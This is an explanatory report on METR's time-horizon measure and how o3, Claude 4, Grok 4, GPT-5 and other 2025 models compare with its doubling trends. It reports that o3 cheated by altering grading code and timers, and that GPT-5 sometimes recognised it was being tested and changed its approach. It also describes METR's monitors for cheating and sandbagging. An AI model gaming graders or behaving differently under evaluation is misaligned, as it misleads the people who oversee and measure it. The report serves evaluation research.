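# How AI models released after March 2025 compared with METR's time-horizon trend

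## The trend METR published in March 2025 and how later models are scored against it

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do without human help. In March 2025 it published a measure called the time horizon, which can be used for both very weak and very strong AI systems, along with the trend in that measure from 2019 to 2025. The measure applies to AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them run commands and read the results. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time people need to complete tasks on which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. METR found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months. Many new models have been released since April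 2025, and they can be compared with an extension of this trend.

Time horizons use human completion time to measure how hard tasks are, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR makes a time horizon

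*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people from a minute to 30 hours. Seven are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 take people a few seconds each. METR added them because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored zero on all the longer tasks, so without them the trend could not have extended back before 2023.

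One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data files by inferring the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster on a graphics chip.

To get those times, METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and security who had about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a one-hour run and a four-hour run average to two hours. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the failed attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and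 critics have raised other objections to the human times.

In the 2025 paper, each agent then made about eight runs at each task, with the same tools the humans had. METR's more recent evaluations use six runs per task. METR scores each run as a success or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance for tasks with graded scores.

Now there is a success rate and a human time for every task, and METR fits a logistic curve through them, separately for each agent:

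$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the task's human time, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and the fit estimates *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average *β* of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

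A made-up agent shows the arithmetic. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of 16-minute tasks and 30% of 256-minute tasks.

- The log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), are 1.39 at 16 minutes and −0.85 at 256 minutes.
- From 16 to 256 minutes is four doublings, and the log-odds fall by 2.23 over them. That gives *β* = 0.56.
- The log-odds reach zero 1.39/0.56 ≈ 2.5 doublings above 16 minutes, which is about 89 minutes.

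The agent's 50% time horizon is 89 minutes, and its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes, more than five times shorter. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, *β*, and is about five when *β* = 0.6. Kwa and colleagues find 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Logistic regression picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures on the 170 tasks most probable. Tasks come in families, such as crosswords of several sizes, and METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n* so that one big family can't dominate. The approach is close to item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, with human time as the measure of each task's difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fully restates the method in those terms.

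The curve is a fair summary of the data, but success rates vary more among tasks of similar length than it suggests. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 per cent figure therefore reflects partly chance variation between runs and partly which task the agent is given.

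METR attaches wide intervals to its numbers because a model's horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. To estimate how much, Kwa and colleagues draw task families at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each drawn family, then runs within each drawn task, and compute the horizons again. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, METR (2026) gives 56 minutes on the original suite, TH1, with an interval of 28 to 94. The lower bound is one doubling below the estimate, and the upper bound is three-quarters of a doubling above it. If horizons double every seven months, the model's place on the trend could be about seven months earlier or five months later than the estimate implies.

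The errors are largely shared between models. If the hour-long tasks in a sample happen to be easy, every model's estimated horizon rises, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than the position of any one model. Shared errors also make comparisons between two models on the same suite more reliable. This benefit should be smaller when the models differ greatly in ability, because different tasks then determine each model's horizon.

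### The line through 2019–2025

The trend itself is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. In the March 2025 version of the paper the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. A quick check with the two endpoints gives nearly the same answer. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of about 2.4 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years later, had one of 59 minutes in that version. That is 10.5 doublings in 2,202 days, or 209 days each. (Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, which fitted badly.)

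METR has been less precise about the rate in plain-language accounts. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* puts it at between one and four doublings a year. A tenfold error in every horizon is only 3.3 doublings, so it shifts the date at which the line reaches any given length by about two years. An error in the doubling time shifts that date by more the further ahead the line is projected.

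There was already reason in March 2025 to doubt the doubling time. The table shows the six frontier models released in 2024 and early 2025. A frontier model is one that had the longest measured horizon yet when it was released. The horizons and dates are METR's, most of them as reproduced on *AI Doubling Rate*, a course website. The fourth column gives the value, on each release date, of a least-squares line through all eleven frontier models since GPT-2. That line has a doubling time of 212 days, the same as the paper's. The last column gives the gap in doublings, which is log₂ of the ratio of the measured horizon to the line's value, so +1 means the measured horizon is twice the line's value and −1 means it is half.

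| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Fitted line (minutes) | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 | 15.9 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18.7 | 18.0 | +0.1 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 | 23.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 October 2024 | 29 | 27.0 | +0.1 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 | 31.2 | +0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 59 | 40.7 | +0.5 |

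The earliest of the six models is well below the trend line and the latest is well above it. A line fitted to these six alone has a doubling time of a little under 120 days.

The apparent speed-up rests on only six data points over nine months and depends heavily on the first, GPT-4o, which sits four-fifths of a doubling below the long-run line. Without it, the doubling time of the remaining five is roughly 140 days. The estimate for 2024 models also changed between versions of the paper, from a doubling time of 104 days in the March version to 143 days in the later one. Kwa and colleagues say they can't tell whether the speed-up is real or noise. Still, it mattered for forecasts, because METR estimated that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models brought the projected arrival of month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years.

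The March 2025 data supported two trend lines. The long record gave a doubling time of seven months, and the recent record, which had few data points, gave about four.

### Scoring a later model

Both lines make a definite prediction for any later date. Start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let its horizon double at the chosen rate:

$$H_{\text{predicted}} = H_{\text{Claude 3.7 Sonnet}} \times 2^{\,d/D}$$

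where *d* is the number of days since 24 February 2025 and *D* is the doubling time, 213 days for the seven-month line and 122 days for the four-month line. The starting horizon is 56 minutes for a model measured on TH1. It is 60 minutes for one measured on TH1.1, the 228-task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, because METR re-measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet there and its horizon came out slightly longer. A model's score is then its gap in doublings, with the predicted horizon in the denominator. Matching the starting value to the suite matters little in this case (60 against 56 is a tenth of a doubling), but it keeps a change of tasks from passing for a change in the models.

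A hypothetical model released on 26 October 2025, 244 days after the starting date, has a measured time horizon of 180 minutes on TH1.1, with an interval of 90 to 400 minutes.

- On the seven-month line the predicted horizon is 60 × 2^(244/213) ≈ 133 minutes. The gap is log₂(180/133) ≈ +0.4.
- On the four-month line it is 60 × 2^(244/122) = 240 minutes. The gap is log₂(180/240) ≈ −0.4.

The model is above the slower line and below the faster one. Its gap of +0.44 on the seven-month line means it came about three months earlier than that trend predicted (0.44 × 213 days = 94 days).

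The interval runs from 90 minutes, more than half a doubling below the seven-month line, to 400 minutes, well above the four-month line, so this measurement can't show which rate is right. Early tests generally have this problem, because the lines separate by only one doubling every 286 days and a typical interval extends about one doubling on each side. A single model from roughly the first half-year is therefore weak evidence for either rate, even if its central estimate falls on one of the lines. The rates become easier to tell apart later. On TH1.1, the seven-month line reaches 3.3 hours after one year and the four-month line reaches 8. By late November 2026 they reach about 8 hours and 37.5 hours, and an interval would have to be very wide to cover both.

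### What the choice of starting point does

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the long-run trend. The line fitted to all eleven frontier models passes through about 41 minutes on its release date, while its horizon was 59 minutes, or 56 in METR's later figures. Starting the seven-month line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore puts it roughly half a doubling above METR's fitted line, which makes every later model's gap about half a doubling smaller. A model with a gap of zero is still ahead of the 2019–2025 fit. In effect, the test builds Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead into the baseline and measures whether later progress continued at the old pace.

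Starting from the measured value in February 2025 makes it harder to argue that progress sped up, but it is reasonable because every later gap would otherwise include a lead that already existed then. The starting point makes almost no difference to the four-month line, because the line through the six recent models passes through about 61 minutes on that date, close to the measured value.

The drawback is that both lines are now anchored to one noisy measurement. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon on TH1 were 28 minutes, the bottom of its interval, every gap would be a full doubling too low. At 94 minutes, every gap would be three-quarters of a doubling too high. Such an error shifts all the later models together, so it does not affect whether the gaps are growing. Steadily widening gaps are therefore better evidence of a faster pace than any single large gap.

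### Why the lines must stay fixed

An out-of-sample test compares a trend with data that had no part in fitting it. Both doubling times here come from models released by 24 February 2025, and the test uses only models released after that date. The gaps in the table of six models are in-sample. Those models were among the data used to fit the line, which pulled it toward them, so the gaps are not evidence that the line predicts anything.

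Refitting the trend as each new model arrives is usually sensible for forecasting the next one, but a refitted line no longer tests the old one. METR's estimate of the doubling time was 212 days in March 2025. It was 207 days in the version of the paper that Kwa and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, which includes o3, OpenAI's model of April 2025. By January 2026, after METR had added models released as late as November 2025, the estimate was 196 days on the same suite. Each revision is small and well within the original interval, but it also moves the line toward the models it was supposed to predict, so a model that beat the March line by a good margin beats the next line by less. A trend that is refitted after every release can never fail, because it only describes the results so far.

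*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software market, uses the same kind of check. It fits the trend only to frontier models from before coding agents took off, then compares that trend with the models that followed. The study notes that this check shows how well the earlier trend tracked later results but cannot confirm that the trend will continue.

### Why only frontier models count

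METR fitted its March 2025 line to models that held the record for time horizon, so only later record-holders can test it. Companies also release many weaker models, some designed to be small and cheap and others from laboratories that are behind. Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B, released in June 2024, had a horizon of 2.2 minutes, almost three doublings below the fitted line for that date. This didn't indicate a slowdown, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed within two weeks at 18.7 minutes. Counting every release would lower the models' average position relative to the line by an amount that depends on how many small models companies chose to release.

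Picking record-holders introduces its own mild upward bias. Measured horizons are noisy, so a model that got lucky in its runs is more likely to set a record than an equally capable one that did not. METR chose the points for the 2019–2025 line in the same way, so much of the bias cancels out when later models are compared with that line. The bias is largest when several models of nearly equal capability are released close together.

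METR's list also omits some models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns against treating the list as a complete record of the strongest models. When it last listed the omissions, in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent releases without a measured horizon. If an omitted model had the longest horizon for a time, the measured frontier was too low during that period, and the next model METR measured will look like a bigger jump than it was.

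## o3 and o4-mini, the first test after publication

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, four weeks after METR published its trend and 51 days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI trains both models to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. o3 set a new record for time horizon, making it the first model that could test the trend out of sample. Its estimated horizon was above both the seven-month line and the four-month line, but its confidence interval included both.

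### How METR tested the two models

METR tested o3 and o4-mini before their release, in what its *Evaluation reports* lists as a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) summarised the evaluation in the models' system card, the safety document it publishes with a release. METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints (versions saved during development), and OpenAI shared some of its internal test results. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini.

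METR measured those two numbers on an updated set of tasks. In *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a forum discussion of the results, a METR employee said the update added newer tasks, clarified instructions and fixed bugs. A commenter in another forum discussion, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, put the updated set at almost 200 tasks. METR retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated tasks and got 54 minutes, so o3's horizon was about two-thirds longer. METR also ran both OpenAI models on the original tasks from the March paper so that it could add them to the trend plot.

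One reader asked whether the comparison with Claude was fair, since METR seemed to have let o3 and o4-mini use up to 16 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, against 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The METR employee mostly didn't expect a higher limit to help Claude, because earlier agents had stopped improving well below the limit, but said the 2 million figure might be out of date.

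o3's 80% time horizon was about 20 minutes, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that gives its 50% horizon as 1 hour 32 minutes. The ratio of 4.6 is typical of earlier models.

### Scoring the two models

METR estimates o3's horizon on the original suite, TH1, at 94 minutes, with an interval of 48 to 165 minutes. The starting value is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, and *d* is 51 days.

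- The seven-month line predicts 56 × 2^(51/213) ≈ 66 minutes. The gap is log₂(94/66) ≈ +0.5.
- The four-month line predicts 56 × 2^(51/122) ≈ 75 minutes. The gap is log₂(94/75) ≈ +0.3.

o3 was half a doubling above the seven-month line, so it reached 94 minutes about three and a half months earlier than the old trend predicted. The interval is too wide to determine which line is right, because it spans 117 minutes and the two predictions are nine minutes apart.

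The fair starting point for o4-mini is the 54 minutes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored on the updated tasks. From there, the seven-month line predicts 64 minutes and the four-month line predicts 72. o4-mini's measured horizon was 75 minutes, which is 0.2 and 0.1 doublings above those predictions and almost exactly on the four-month line. If its interval is as wide in proportion as o3's, it runs from roughly 38 to 132 minutes and also contains both predictions. o4-mini doesn't count as a frontier model here, because o3 came out on the same day with a longer horizon.

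### How often o3 cheated, and how METR counted it

In some runs o3 raised its score without solving the problem. It altered the code that graded its work, or it found and submitted an answer that the grading code had already computed. On a task to speed up a graphics-chip program, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, according to OpenAI's summary, for example by changing the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

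OpenAI puts the overall rate of cheating at roughly 1% of attempts, but the rate varied greatly between tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, the source of most of the longer tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research-engineering problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which works out to at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time. METR thinks o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder and used different agent software. The rates are for a pre-release version of o3, and METR saw similar behaviour in the released one.

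METR probably missed some cases of cheating. On RE-Bench it looked for implausibly high scores. HCAST scores are capped, so there it had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs. People then reviewed the runs flagged by either method. When METR tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs by an older model, the high-score check caught three cases of cheating and the transcript reader caught four, for a total of five distinct cases.

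When calculating time horizons, METR scores a successful cheat as zero, the same as a failed run. Suppose an agent succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 20% of runs and cheats successfully in another 10%.

- If the cheats count as failures, a curve through the two points gives a horizon of 114 minutes.
- If METR dropped those runs altogether, the horizon would be 119 minutes.
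- If the cheats count as successes, it is 144 minutes, a third of a doubling above the first figure.

The effect on o3 should be smaller than in this example because the real fit uses many more tasks, most of them from collections where o3 rarely or never cheated. Some later models cheat so often that their estimates depend mainly on how the cheating runs are counted, but for o3 other sources of uncertainty are larger.

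### Why o3 has several time horizons

METR has measured o3 more than once, and the results differ by more than the two lines did in April 2025. When METR switched to TH1.1 in January 2026, it also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR reran o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both task sets with both kinds of software, so each o3 result can be compared with a Claude result obtained the same way. All horizons in the table are in minutes.

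| Tasks | Software | o3 (95% interval) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gap to seven-month line | Gap to four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | Vivaria | 94 (48–165) | 56 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| TH1 | Inspect | 78 (39–150) | 59 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| TH1.1 | Vivaria | 116 (72–192) | 56 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| TH1.1 | Inspect | 121 (74–201) | 60 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

o3 is above the seven-month line in every row. Its lead over the four-month line is anywhere from nothing to more than half a doubling.

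o3's estimate fell from 94 to 78 minutes when METR changed only the software, from Vivaria to Inspect. METR compared scores task by task and found that o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better on Vivaria. It suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, the program that prompts a model and carries out its commands, suited them slightly better. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on Inspect, at 164 minutes against 122 on Vivaria. And on the TH1.1 tasks, o3's results were nearly the same in METR's side-by-side runs, at 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. (The 121 in the table is METR's main published estimate.) If Vivaria's scaffold suited o3 better, the advantage should have shown up on the TH1.1 tasks too, so some of the drop to 78 is probably chance.

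Changing the tasks had a larger effect. With Vivaria used both times, the move from TH1 to TH1.1 raised o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 116. METR had few tasks of about that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay critical of how people use the measure, counts only 14 that take people between one and four hours. Replacing or rewriting a handful of those can shift the estimate noticeably.

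The conference version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives another estimate of o3's time horizon, about 110 minutes. It isn't clear why this is higher than 94. One possible source is RE-Bench, where the paper gives o3 a success rate of 40% against 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On HCAST the two models were much closer, at 65% and 58%. RE-Bench contributes only seven tasks, but they are among the longest in the suite, and METR found most of the cheating there. If the paper's analysis let through some cheating that METR later caught, the horizon estimate would be too high, though this is a guess. RE-Bench results can vary widely, as METR's April evaluation reported a separate result on just five RE-Bench tasks, where o3 did worse than other models.

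These estimates are all for a single model, and the highest is 1.55 times the lowest. If time horizons double every seven months, that difference equals about four and a half months of progress.

### What one early result could show about the rate

Models measured on the same tasks share much of their error, so o3's lead was more certain than the wide intervals make it look. In the four rows of the table, o3's horizon is between 1.3 and 2.1 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. o3 was released 51 days later, and over that time the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.18 if it doubled every seven months, or 1.34 if it doubled every four. o3's ratio exceeded the slower rate in all four rows and the faster rate in three, and roughly matched the faster rate in the other.

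Kwa and colleagues ran a formal test and found o3 above the long-run trend with *p* = 0.006. If o3 belonged on the trend, a result that far above it would occur about six times in a thousand. The finding held when they changed the method, for example by giving partial credit. They compared o3 with the fitted 2019–2025 trend rather than the seven-month line. The March fit reaches about 48 minutes by o3's release date, so o3's 94 minutes is almost a doubling above it. Nearly half of that gap was already present with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test is good evidence that the frontier in early 2025 was ahead of the 2019–2025 trend, but weaker evidence that the gap was still growing.

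o3 said even less about how fast the new pace was. Read literally, going from 56 minutes to 94 in 51 days means a doubling every 68 days, far faster than either line. But the record moves in jumps when companies release models, and the time between two releases from different companies is mostly an accident of their schedules. One jump can't give a reliable rate. Nor could a single later model settle the matter soon: o3's interval is about 1.8 doublings wide, and the two lines are that far apart only after about 17 months, in July 2026.

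METR's staff treated the result as a sign of faster progress. In the April forum discussion, one of them wrote that the horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months over the previous year. At that pace, models would reach 16 hours, too long for HCAST to measure, in another 12 months. The same person guessed that the fast pace would hold only for well-defined tasks with automatic scoring, and that the horizon on more realistic work would keep doubling every seven months. They reasoned that companies can more easily use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, when a computer can check the answer. The models' frequent cheating supported this guess, since it suggested that such training was also teaching behaviour of no use in real work.

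By July 2025, METR reported time horizons of about 100 minutes, which had doubled roughly every four months since 2024. Its main new evidence was a set of time horizons it estimated from published scores on other people's benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling around every 20 months. METR warned that any single benchmark's result was noisy.

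These results made it less likely that the faster growth was a quirk of METR's own tasks. They did less to resolve the shortage of models, since much the same few frontier models set the records on many of these benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, so they said their confidence in the faster trend was low. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also said cautiously that recent data suggested capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster" than the long-term trend.

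The guess about realistic work remained untested. In its July study, METR expected models to find benchmarks easier than real tasks in the same field, because benchmark tasks are easy to run and score and therefore easy to train on. METR could not tell whether models' performance on real tasks lags by a constant factor or improves more slowly.

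## Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 in mid-2025

o3 held the record for time horizon for 84 days. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google all released models in that time, and METR measured every one of them below o3. xAI's Grok 4 passed it in July 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 set further records in the first week of August. GPT-5 had the longest horizon, at 138 minutes. That was half a doubling above the seven-month line and almost exactly on the four-month line.

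### The models METR measured

The table lists eight models released between 22 May and 7 August 2025, with their time horizons on METR's original suite, TH1. The figures with intervals come from METR's January 2026 comparison of its two suites. The figures for DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also METR's, but are taken from *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces them.

| Model | Released (2025) | 50% time horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Gap to seven-month line | Gap to four-month line | Record? |
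|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 75 (38–132) | 0.0 | −0.3 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 86 (44–144) | +0.2 | −0.1 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 28 May | 32 | −1.2 | −1.6 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 5 June | 40 | −1.0 | −1.3 | No |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 109 (48–235) | +0.3 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 114 (56–215) | +0.3 | −0.3 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | 45 | −1.1 | −1.6 | No |
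| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 (68–281) | +0.5 | 0.0 | Yes |

METR's first figures for the two Claude 4 models were slightly lower, at 68 minutes for Sonnet and 80 for Opus. Both models were behind o3's 94 minutes on either set of figures.

Grok 4 beat o3's record time horizon by 15 minutes, about a fifth of a doubling. Claude Opus 4.1 then beat Grok 4 by five minutes and held the record for two days. The models' estimates share some errors, so their order is more reliable than the wide intervals suggest, but a five-minute gap is still too small to show whether Opus 4.1 was better than Grok 4. Their order doesn't affect the scoring, since both are about a third of a doubling above the seven-month line and slightly below the four-month line.

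DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released two days before GPT-5, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both had less than half the time horizon predicted by the seven-month line. R1's horizon of 32 minutes was close to that of Anthropic's best model in October 2024, about seven months earlier, and gpt-oss-120b's was slightly longer than o1's in December. Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't open-weight, but with a horizon of 40 minutes it was also about six months behind the leaders on this kind of work. That summer METR also published horizons for older open-weight models. DeepSeek's V3 had a horizon of 18 minutes in its December 2024 version and 23 minutes in its March 2025 version, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had one of five minutes.

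### What a model below the record can show

Claude Sonnet 4 fits the seven-month line better than any other model in the table. The line predicts 74 minutes for its release date, and METR measured 75. This match doesn't support the line, because only models that set a record test it. When Sonnet 4 was released on 22 May 2025, the record was o3's 94 minutes, so any score below that would have left the record unchanged. For the same reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of −1.0 isn't evidence against the line. It shows how far Google was behind the leader on METR's tasks.

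The record can fall behind a trend line between releases, because the line keeps rising while the record stays the same. A line that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes and has doubling time *D* reaches o3's 94 minutes after *D* × log₂(94/56) ≈ 0.75*D* days. The four-month line reaches that level after 91 days, on 26 May 2025, and the seven-month line after 159 days, on 2 August. The frontier was therefore behind the four-month line from late May, and just before Grok 4's release it was more than a third of a doubling behind. It never fell behind the seven-month line, because Grok 4 was released three weeks before 2 August.

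If no company had beaten o3 for much longer, the run of weaker releases would have become evidence of a slowdown. The four-month line passes 165 minutes, the top of o3's confidence interval, in early September 2025, and the seven-month line passes it in late January 2026. If o3 had still held the record after those dates, it would have been below the lines even if its true horizon were 165 minutes. The evidence would have become strong sooner, because if o3's true horizon were that high, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was probably above 56 minutes too, and a line starting from a higher point would reach 165 minutes earlier.

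A half-year without a new record could be due to the timing of releases, but that explanation would be much weaker if Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all released their best models and all fallen short. OpenAI's o3 held the record for 84 days, which was not unusual, as o1 had held it for 81.

### GPT-5 against the two lines

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is a system of several models, with a router that sends each request to one of them. METR tested gpt-5-thinking, the model that reasons at length before answering.

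- The seven-month line predicts 56 × 2^(164/213) ≈ 95 minutes. The gap is log₂(138/95) ≈ +0.5.
- The four-month line predicts 56 × 2^(164/122) ≈ 142 minutes. The gap is log₂(138/142) ≈ 0.0.

The seven-month trend doesn't reach GPT-5's 138-minute time horizon until late November 2025, so GPT-5 was nearly four months early by that trend and on time by the faster one. The confidence interval for GPT-5's horizon, 68 to 281 minutes, is two doublings wide. The two trends' predictions are less than 0.6 doublings apart, and both are well inside that interval.

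### What METR tested and how it checked the result

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises METR's three-week evaluation of the model. METR assessed whether GPT-5 could speed up AI research more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people. It judged all of these unlikely. Its main measure of capability was the time horizon, which it estimated at release to be 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR's later figures for GPT-5 on TH1 differ from the release estimate by only two or three minutes.

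A measured time horizon can understate a model's ability, and METR looked for several possible causes. One is saturation, where a model solves nearly every task in a suite and the remaining tasks may be broken, so that a better model could not score higher. METR sorted GPT-5's failures by cause and found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and that METR was confident it lacked the ability to solve. A better model could therefore still score higher, although METR thought GPT-5 might be getting close to the suite's limit.

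Some of the other failures occurred because the task's instructions were ambiguous or the task required something that the agent's software didn't provide. METR measured the effect in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. Removing seven tasks it judged faulty raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, to roughly 175 minutes. METR acknowledges that this correction is biased, because it looked for faults only in failed runs and so would have kept any faulty task that a model happened to pass.

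With the faulty tasks removed, GPT-5's score of 175 minutes would put its gap from the predicted 95 minutes at +0.9 instead of +0.5. That comparison would be unfair because the trend line starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with those tasks included. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both gained 28% when METR removed the tasks. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have gained as much, GPT-5's gap is still +0.5.

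METR also considered whether GPT-5 might be deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. It had access to the model's reasoning in some of the tests, and an automated monitor built on o4-mini found no clear evidence of sandbagging across 789 runs. People who read the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes worked out that it was being tested and changed its approach in response. In one run it correctly named the METR task, while in others it guessed the wrong organisation. METR believes a sufficiently capable model could fake poor results, because the evaluation had no rigorous countermeasures, but it thinks doing so strategically without being caught was well beyond GPT-5. METR also reports that automated review of the reasoning caught many cases of cheating.

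For the rest, METR relied on OpenAI, which stated that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model or trained it to disguise its reasoning, and that it knew of no internal tools or prompting methods that would drastically improve performance. OpenAI also said that the measured abilities matched what it expected from the growth in training compute. These assurances matter for the trend as well as for safety, because a time horizon measures only what a model achieves with the software METR gives it. If OpenAI had known a much better way to run GPT-5, METR's figure of 138 minutes would have been an underestimate.

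METR added that its conclusions would probably still hold after further development, as long as the improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement was 0.55 doublings of the time horizon, which takes about four months if the horizon doubles every seven months and a little over two if it doubles every four. How long the conclusions held therefore depended on which rate OpenAI's models were following.

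### Why METR called GPT-5 both on trend and above it

According to OpenAI's summary, METR judged GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes "consistent with the long-term trend". Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said at the time that GPT-5 was "somewhat above-trend", as Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported. In its progress report that summer, METR suggested that recent progress might be faster than the long-term trend.

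These statements are compatible because they compare different parts of GPT-5's result, its confidence interval and its central estimate, with the trend line. A result is consistent with a trend if its confidence interval contains the trend's prediction. GPT-5's interval runs from 68 to 281 minutes, so it is consistent with both 95 and 142 minutes. Barnes's phrase fits the central estimate, which is above the long-term prediction. METR made the same kind of comparison more explicitly for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, placing its result between the seven-month and four-month predictions and inside the intervals of both.

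The finding that GPT-5 was on trend also mattered for safety. METR wanted to know whether the model was a surprising jump that would invalidate what METR had learned from earlier models. GPT-5 was half a doubling above the trend line, which is too small a gap to be that kind of jump.

However, "consistent" is a weak standard here. METR's original fit to the 2019–2025 models is lower than the seven-month line because it passes below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it predicts a time horizon of only about 70 minutes on GPT-5's release date. GPT-5's measured time horizon was twice that, but the prediction still counts as consistent because it is two minutes above the lower end of GPT-5's interval.

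Comparing GPT-5 directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a more precise result because the two share much of their measurement error. GPT-5's horizon was 2.5 times as long. Over the 164 days between their releases, doubling every seven months would multiply the horizon by 1.7, and doubling every four months by 2.5. This favours the faster rate for that period but doesn't prove it, because o3's ratio to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 depending on which tasks and software METR used, and a similar range around 2.5 could extend down to about 1.7.

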